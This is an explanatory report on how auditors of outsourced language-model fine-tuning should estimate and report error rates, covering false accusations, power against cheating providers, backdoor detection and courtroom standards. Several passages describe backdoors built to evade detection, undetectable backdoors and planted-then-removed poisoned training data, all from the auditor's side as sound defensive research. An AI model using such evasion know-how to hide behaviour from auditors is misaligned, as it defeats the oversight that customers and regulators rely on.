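Researchers often leave out training runs that failed to learn the task. This is reasonable in a study of how well a method works, but it can make an estimate of the false-accusation rate too low, because an honest provider can also have a bad run. Suppose an auditor trains 100 honest models, and five collapse and fail the test. The upper bound on the rate is 10.2%. If the auditor drops the five, the remaining 95 have no failures and the bound falls to 3.1%. In vTune, dropping failed runs would remove the honest models that didn't learn the signature, whose failures are the errors the auditor is trying to count.

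An auditor may drop failed runs only if an honest provider would notice the failure and train again before delivery. The contract should then require that check, and the auditor should use the same rule to decide which runs failed.

Khilar kept the Qwen models out of the main count because they had learned the task poorly, with clean models answering 57% of questions correctly. Khilar also excluded one model that had lost its backdoor, and states both decisions openly. Excluding the model that lost its backdoor is sensible for measuring how often the method finds a working backdoor, but that model belongs in the count if the question is whether someone tampered with the training data.

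### The secret recipe

An accused provider can therefore defend itself by saying that it trained the model honestly and that the result looks odd because of an unusual recipe, which is a trade secret. Khilar's two clean models at a quarter of the learning rate show that this may be true, but a provider who cheated can say the same.

Suppose some honest providers in the product-manual example use a gentler training recipe. Their models average 60 correct answers instead of 70, with the same standard deviation of 10. Cheap substitutes still average 40.

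| Threshold | Honest, usual recipe: accused | Honest, gentler recipe: accused | Cheats missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 40 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 50% |

If the customer keeps the threshold at 50, honest providers who use the gentler recipe face seven times the stated risk of failing the audit. Lowering the threshold to 40 protects them, but half the cheats then pass. A recipe that gives even lower scores would require an even lower threshold. The customer has to decide which recipes count as honest and can't use statistics to settle the question.

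A contract can fix the training recipe in advance. The null hypothesis then becomes "the provider trained with this recipe", and an unannounced change of learning rate is itself a breach. This is probably the best remedy for a customer who knows good settings and can write them into the order. A fixed recipe also makes replication possible. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) proposes that a client send the same job to several providers, measure the distances between the returned models, and test at the 1% level whether the main provider's model is out of line. This assumes that dishonest providers don't cooperate with one another. The distances also aren't independent, because some of them share a model, so the client should check the 1% rate on honest jobs. Fixing the recipe by contract isn't an option for a publisher who suspects a developer,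 because the two have no contract.

Disclosure after the accusation is weaker. The auditor can train new reference models with the disclosed recipe and see whether the suspect falls within their range, but a provider who has seen the accusation can search for a recipe that would explain the result. The disclosed data may also be false. Jin and colleagues describe an employee who adds backdoor examples to the training set and removes them after training. A sealed record from before the training rules out a recipe invented afterwards, but it can't prove that the provider followed the recorded one. The auditor can check some settings directly, such as the rank of an adapter, which is visible in the dimensions of its matrices.

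If neither a contract nor disclosure is available, the auditor can draw reference runs from many plausible recipes, but the resulting bound applies only to the average over that mix. With 300 honest runs, 30 from each of ten recipes, and no failures, the average failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. For any one recipe, the bound from its 30 runs is 9.5%. A provider who always uses the same recipe faces that recipe's rate in every audit, not the average. The auditor could instead set the threshold by the worst recipe in the collection, but would then miss more violations, as the table shows. Under either approach, a provider can still claim to have used a recipe outside the collection.

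Adjusting the statistic can reduce the dependence on the recipe, as Khilar's rescaling did for the learning rate. This works for differences the auditor has thought of and tested.

### No natural population of violations

The promise defines honest training, at least in principle. Nothing defines a typical broken promise. A provider might skip all the work or a quarter of it, and someone who plants a backdoor can choose the trigger, the behaviour and the number of poisoned examples. A study's average power is therefore an average over whichever violations the researchers decided to build:

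```
average power = w₁ × power₁ + w₂ × power₂ + …     (the shares w add up to 1)
```

Khilar's results show how much the method's success rate depends on the share of each kind of backdoor. The method was tested on the harder task of naming part of the trigger phrase, and it succeeded for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two architectures. Khilar also built backdoors meant to avoid the method, which succeeded on 12 of 14 of one kind and none of 16 of another. The table applies these rates to three hypothetical mixtures of these backdoors.

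| Ordinary | Evasive, 12 of 14 found | Evasive, 0 of 16 found | Average success | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 5% | 93% | 0% |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 62% | 0% |
| 10% | 20% | 70% | 27% | 0% |

The method is the same in every row, yet a researcher could honestly report 93% or 27%. Bulut's detection rates ranged from 0% to 88% across backdoors, so they would allow a similar choice. Testing more models of each kind would make the individual rates more precise, but it wouldn't determine the share of each kind.

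An average makes sense when the violator isn't reacting to the test. A regulator might know from past inspections roughly how often providers skip all, half or a tenth of the training, and could weight the rates accordingly. But someone planting a backdoor can read about the test and choose a kind that it misses, so the relevant figure is the lowest power over all the violations that the attacker could carry out. An auditor can measure power only for violations that somebody has built, so the lowest measured power is, apart from sampling error, an upper limit on the true worst case.

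Averages hide differences in audits for undisclosed data too. In Shi and colleagues' benchmark, the best test that needed no labelled examples had an AUC of 0.59 for data from the first stage of training, 0.78 for the middle stage and 0.67 for the last. The kind of data explains most of this, with curated maths problems much easier to detect than other text. A news publisher should expect a weaker test than the average of 0.68 suggests. (Larger models were easier to audit here, unlike in Lelle's experiments. The average AUC of the same test rose from 0.63 for 1 billion weights to 0.70 for 13 billion, with little further gain at 32 billion.)

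### The queries can matter more than the violation

For an auditor who can only query the model, power also depends on what the auditor asks. *Trust from afar*, a study presented at ICML 2026, measures how many queries are needed to distinguish a trusted GPT-2 model from altered versions, including fine-tuned, compressed and backdoored ones. The number depended more on the choice of queries than on the kind of alteration. One backdoored model passed every ordinary set of queries, but a single query designed around its trigger exposed it.

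A simple model explains why. If each query has an independent probability q of setting off the hidden behaviour, and the auditor recognises it on sight, then

```
power after n queries = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ
```

If each query has a probability q of 0.1% of exposing the backdoor, a thousand queries will catch it 63% of the time. One query is enough when q is 100%, and no number is enough when q is 0. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger doesn't know q either, so a large number of queries is no evidence that the audit has high power.

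A set of queries that works on one model may also fail on another. Lelle planted the same backdoor in a Qwen model and a Llama model with the same training examples. The Qwen model learned to react to a rare abbreviation in the trigger phrase, while the Llama model reacted mainly to the phrase's first word. An auditor who measured power on Qwen with prompts built around the abbreviation could badly overestimate power on Llama.

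There is some hidden behaviour that no test can detect. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that for one class of networks, backdoored and honest models can be almost impossible to tell apart, even with access to all the weights.

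## How to report an estimated error rate

A reader who sees a false-positive rate of 2% in an audit report can't tell whether the auditor trained 50 models or 5,000, or whether any of them used the accused provider's learning rate. Forensic science and medicine have faced this problem for longer, and auditors can borrow their rules. In 2016, PCAST, a council of scientists that advised the US president, reviewed methods such as fingerprint and bullet comparison and set out how experts should measure and state error rates. In medicine, *STARD 2015* lists 30 items that every study of a diagnostic test should report (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015). *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* is a version for medical tests that use AI (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

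A checklist alone improves reporting only modestly. After the first STARD checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies appeared in 2003, studies reported about 1.4 more of its items on average. According to *TRIAGE*, a paper on evaluating medical AI, papers on AI diagnosis still often omit how the researchers chose the threshold and how uncertain the results are.

### What to include and why

An audit report should state the null hypothesis in a full sentence, because "Type-1 error: 2%" can refer to false accusations in one audit and missed violations in another. It should also give the source of each error rate. A bound that follows from the auditor's own random draw holds for any training recipe, while a rate measured on trained models holds only for models like those. For vTune, the report would list the calculated 10⁻⁴⁵ next to the measured 0 failures in 14 runs.

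For a measured rate, the reader needs a description of the reference population: the base model, the data and the range of recipes. PCAST says test samples should resemble real cases, so a study of complete, clean fingerprints is irrelevant to smudged partial ones. Bossuyt and colleagues warn that a study that uses only healthy people as controls may not show how a test performs in practice. Similarly, if an auditor measures false accusations only on easy, ordinary fine-tunes, the rate may not hold in practice.

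The report should give raw counts and an upper bound on the error rate, and list training runs separately from queries. If a method makes no errors in 100 independent tests, PCAST recommends that the expert tell a jury the error rate could be as high as 3%. PCAST accepts four ways of computing the bound, which give between 1.9% and 3.2% here. The auditor should name one before testing, since choosing afterwards could lower the bound by a third or more.

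The reader also needs to know when the auditor fixed the threshold. PCAST considers it inappropriate to change a validation study's protocol after seeing the results, and Bossuyt and colleagues ask researchers to say which thresholds they set in advance and which they explored later.

An average error rate can hide a high rate in one group. For DNA evidence, PCAST calls for false-positive rates for the major ethnic groups as well as for the whole population. For fine-tuned models, the groups are training recipes and kinds of data, and the auditor should report the highest group rate beside the average.

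Bossuyt and colleagues ask for a diagram that accounts for every participant, including those who dropped out. Bulut gives a similar account of 1,520 fine-tuned models, of which 1,462 passed a check that they had learned what they were meant to learn. The breakdown is more useful than the total because it shows that all 960 clean models used to estimate the false-positive rates passed, so exclusions can't have lowered those rates. The exclusions matter most for models with hidden rules proposed by another AI model, because more than half of those models were removed.

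The report should name the violations nobody tested. Bulut, for example, states that the study includes no attacker who knows the method and no reference models from a different recipe.

An auditor's past verdicts can't replace any of this. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the FBI knew of one mistake in 11 million identifications. As PCAST points out, this assumes that every mistake had come to light. An audit firm could likewise say that no provider has overturned its findings, but an honest provider that was wrongly accused may have no way to prove its innocence.

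### A completed report

The report below is for an invented audit that uses the exam on product manuals. A score below 50 is a finding against the provider, a score of 60 or more is a pass, and anything in between is inconclusive. The contract allows a range of learning rates.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The provider trained the agreed base model on the customer's whole file, at a learning rate the contract allows |
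| Result | 47 correct answers out of 100: finding against the provider |
| Error rates bounded by design | None |
| Error rates measured by training | False accusations and missed violations |
| Reference population | Same base model and file; 80 runs at the usual learning rate and 20 at the lowest allowed |
| Independent honest runs | 100, each with its own seed and one exam |
| Verdicts on honest models | 4 against, 18 inconclusive, 78 passes |
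| False-accusation rate | 4% for this mix of recipes; upper bound 8.9% (Clopper-Pearson) |
| Worst subgroup | Lowest learning rate: 3 of 20 accused; upper bound 34% |
| Thresholds | Fixed after 30 pilot runs, which are not in the count |
| Excluded runs | 3 of 103 crashed because of hardware faults; none left out for a low score |
| Power, cheap substitute for training | 17 of 20 accused; lower bound 66% |
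| Power, training on half the file | 5 of 20 accused; lower bound 10% |
| Violations not tested | A different base model, hidden behaviour, a provider who knows the exam questions |

The audit's finding is weak evidence if the provider used the lowest learning rate, so the customer should ask about the learning rate first. If the provider had passed, the customer still couldn't have concluded that it used the whole file, because the audit detects few providers who train on half.

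A bad report on the same exam might read: "We audited honest models 1,000 times without a false alarm. The false-positive rate is 0% and the accuracy is 96%." The 1,000 audits could be 100 exams for each of ten models, all trained at the usual learning rate. With no false alarms in ten models, the upper bound on the false-positive rate is 26%. Even if the test wrongly flags 2.3% of such models, it has a 79% chance of flagging none of the ten. PCAST recommends that courts never permit claims of a "zero" or "negligible" error rate.

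An auditor with room for only one sentence could write, "Using this test, we accused 4 of 100 honest models, so its false-accusation rate could be as high as 8.9% on average and 34% at the lowest learning rate."

### Detection at low false-positive rates

The "accuracy: 96%" in the bad report is also uninformative, because it mixes the two errors. Most early research on membership tests reported this kind of average. Carlini and colleagues argued against it in 2021, using a simple test that takes a low loss on an image as a sign that the model trained on it. The test was right 60% of the time on an equal mix of training and unseen images, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable. It detected no training images at all when the threshold was set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The test was good at recognising images that the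 model had not trained on, which does not help someone prove that a developer used their data.

"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two imaginary tests. Test A identifies 0.1% of people's records with certainty and guesses on the rest. Test B is right 50.05% of the time on everyone. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but only A could support an accusation. The AUC, which is about 50.1% for A, has the same weakness because it averages over all false-positive rates, including ones no auditor would accept.

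Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the detection rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and plotting the full ROC curve on a logarithmic scale. Recent audits of fine-tuned models have moved toward this practice. The auditing-agent study reported its main result at a false-positive rate of 1%, and Bulut fixed a threshold and reported both error rates at it.

Bulut's results show that methods with similar average scores can have very different error rates. The AI reviewer and the simple script had balanced accuracies of 92.8% and 88.8% across seven groups of reviews, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both caught 40 of the 47 backdoored models, but the script flagged almost four times as many clean ones. A third method, a small trained classifier, had an AUC of 0.945, close to the reviewer's 0.968, but it caught only 15 of the 47 at the threshold Bulut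 had fixed in advance. It matched the reviewer's 40 only when Bulut reset the threshold using the test results, which an auditor can't do with a new model.

It isn't always sensible to report the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues could count false positives on 25,000 unseen images, but an auditor who has to count training runs needs almost 3,000 honest models to bound a rate that low. With 100 models, the auditor should report the detection rate at a threshold whose false-positive rate those 100 can bound, and omit the part of the ROC curve at lower false-positive rates.

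### Inconclusive verdicts

Adding an "inconclusive" verdict can reduce both errors at once, which moving a single threshold can't do. In the product-manual example, a threshold of 55 produces 6.7% false accusations and 6.7% missed violations. With thresholds at 50 and 60, both rates fall to 2.3%, but 13.6% of each group are inconclusive.

"Inconclusive" is also the right verdict when the test provides no useful information about the model, for example because the provider used a recipe outside the reference population. The same applies to the adapters in Bulut's study. The weight analysis flagged none of them, backdoored or not, so the absence of a flag doesn't show that an adapter is clean. Bulut also ran 20 reviews with no evidence page, and the AI reviewer gave a risk of exactly 50 each time. That score is reasonable without evidence, but a yes-or-no rule that flags only scores above 50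 counts it as a pass.

The false-positive rate also depends on whether inconclusive results are counted. In an extreme example from PCAST, a method gives 990 inconclusive results, 10 false positives and no correct results. Its false-positive rate is 1% if all 1,000 results are counted, although every verdict it reaches is wrong. Bulut cites a similar case, an experiment in which two AI models checked 103 public models that nobody had tampered with. One flagged a single model and gave no verdict on the other 102, so false alarms made up 1% of its audits and 100% of its verdicts.

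PCAST therefore recommends that experts leave inconclusive results out of the false-positive rate they give a jury. This can mislead too, if dishonest providers get inconclusive verdicts more often than honest ones. A cheat might manage that by refusing exam questions or withholding records. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 providers of each kind:

| | Against | Inconclusive | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
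| Honest | 30 | 0 | 970 |
| Cheating | 90 | 900 | 10 |

Among audits with conclusive verdicts, the auditor accuses 90% of cheating providers and 3% of honest ones, so a cheating provider looks 30 times as likely to be accused. Among all audits, the rates are 9% and 3%, so a cheating provider is only three times as likely to be accused. The auditor should publish the whole table so that readers can calculate the rates they need.

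EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, a guide to the STARD item on this subject, notes that some medical tests are inconclusive up to 40% of the time. It describes a cautious option of counting every inconclusive result as an error. In the invented audit, that would raise the false-accusation rate from 4% to 22%. The 22% rate is the relevant one if the customer withholds payment after an inconclusive verdict, so the contract should specify what happens after such a verdict.

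### Why an error rate is not the probability of guilt

As the product-manual example showed, a test with a low false-accusation rate can still accuse more honest providers than cheats. The balance depends partly on that rate, which an auditor who estimates it by training models knows only approximately. Suppose 1,000 providers take an audit, and 20 of them (2%) cheat while 980 are honest. The audit has a power of 90% and a false-accusation rate of 2.2%, the rate Bulut measured.

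```
cheats accused:             0.90  × 20   =  18
honest providers accused:   0.022 × 980  =  21.6

share of the accused who cheated  =  18 / (18 + 21.6)  =  45%
```

Only 18 of about 40 accusations are right. Bulut's upper bound on the Type-1 error rate was about 4.1%. At that rate, the audit would accuse 40 honest providers, and only 31% of all the providers it accused would be cheats.

The answer depends heavily on how common cheating is among the providers tested, which usually nobody knows.

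| Share of providers who cheat | Accused who cheated, at a 2.2% false-accusation rate | At 4.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 2% |
| 2% | 45% | 31% |
| 10% | 82% | 71% |
| 50% | 98% | 96% |

An audit report should give both error rates and perhaps a table like this one, but no single probability of guilt, because people can disagree about the starting odds. A regulator who screens the whole market may be near the top of the table, while a customer who audits one provider because a former employee reported it may be near the bottom. PCAST describes a similar choice in forensics, where some statisticians would start from even odds for a match with a single suspect, but from odds of 100,000 to 1 against for a match found by searching a database of 100,000 samples.

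Repeating an audit often produces the same false alarm, because the cause is a lasting feature of the model. When Bulut had the AI reviewer re-examine the seven clean models that had been flagged, this time under different instructions, it flagged five of them again. If five-sevenths of the wrongly accused providers failed a second audit, along with all 18 cheating providers, only 54% of the remaining accusations would be correct. If the second audit instead used a different test with the same error rates but independent errors, about 16 cheating providers and, on average, less than one honest provider would still be accused.

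(People can misread the upper bound in much the same way. PCAST describes a 95% bound as leaving a 5% chance that the true rate is higher. Strictly, the 95% belongs to the method: in at least 95% of studies, the bound it produces will be at or above the true rate. PCAST's other wording, that the rate "might be as high as" the bound, is safer.)

### Error rates in court

Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that a data owner who accuses a developer must convince a third party, such as a judge, that the test rarely leads to false accusations. US federal judges already consider a method's known or potential error rate when they assess scientific evidence. It is one of the factors from the Supreme Court's 1993 Daubert decision listed in JD Supra's *The New Daubert Standard*.

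Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, changed in December 2023. According to the official note to the amendment, quoted on the evidence-law website Team Evidence, judges should receive an estimate of a forensic method's error rate where possible. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) explains that the side offering the testimony must show that it meets the rule, and that the judge should check that experts do not overstate their conclusions.

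None of this sets a maximum error rate. PCAST wrote that a false-positive rate should "certainly be less than 5 percent", and perhaps much lower. *The Source and Soundness of PCAST's 5% Rule* (2017) criticises the council for not explaining where the figure came from. In a later addendum, PCAST said the acceptable level depends on context. The calculation for 1,000 providers supports that view. At a false-accusation rate of 5%, the audit would accuse 49 honest providers along with the 18 cheats. That might be tolerable if an accusation led only to a request for records.

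PCAST does not consider a low error rate from one study enough. It accepted fingerprint analysis based on two good studies, although the upper bounds on the error rate were 1 in 306 and 1 in 18. It found that firearms analysis fell short because only one suitable study existed, even though that study's upper bound was 1 in 46. Bulut's upper bound is about 1 in 25, also from one study, so by this standard other groups would have to repeat the work before anyone used the method as evidence in court.

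If an AI agent carries out the audit, a court might see its output without an expert to question. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 702 does not clearly cover that case. The committee drafted a new Rule 707, under which the side offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. Some commenters wanted unbiased validation tests to be enough. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee above Furman's sent the proposal back for further study in June 2026.

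### What 5, 30 or 300 runs allow

Few customers can afford hundreds of training runs to check one order, so many cheats would go unchallenged if every accusation required that many. An auditor with a small budget can still make a weaker claim. The table assumes that the test accuses none of the honest models. Its last column uses the upper bound as the false-accusation rate and assumes that 2% of providers cheat and that the test has 90% power.

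| Honest runs | Upper bound | Lowest p-value from ranking | Accused who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 17% | 4% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3.2% | 16% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 65% |

With five runs, the auditor can publish the five scores and say that the provider's score lies far below all of them. That justifies asking for the training logs, but it does not support any useful claim about the false-accusation rate. Five runs can still be enough to reject a bad test. If the test accuses two of the five honest models, the 95% lower bound on its false-accusation rate is 7.6%, which is above PCAST's limit.

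With 30 runs, the auditor can say that the rate is probably below 10% for that recipe. This is enough to choose which providers to investigate, or to ask one to repeat the job at its own expense. A public accusation would also need other evidence.

With 300 runs, the auditor can claim a false-positive rate below 1% if all the runs used the recipe in question. A finding would then be strong evidence against a provider the customer already had reason to suspect. If the auditor screened the whole market, about a third of the accused providers could still be innocent, so the auditor would need to follow up each finding with a different kind of test.

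An auditor who can't afford even five runs needs either a shared reference population or a test that uses a random draw to limit false accusations. An auditor who has neither should report the false-accusation rate as unknown.
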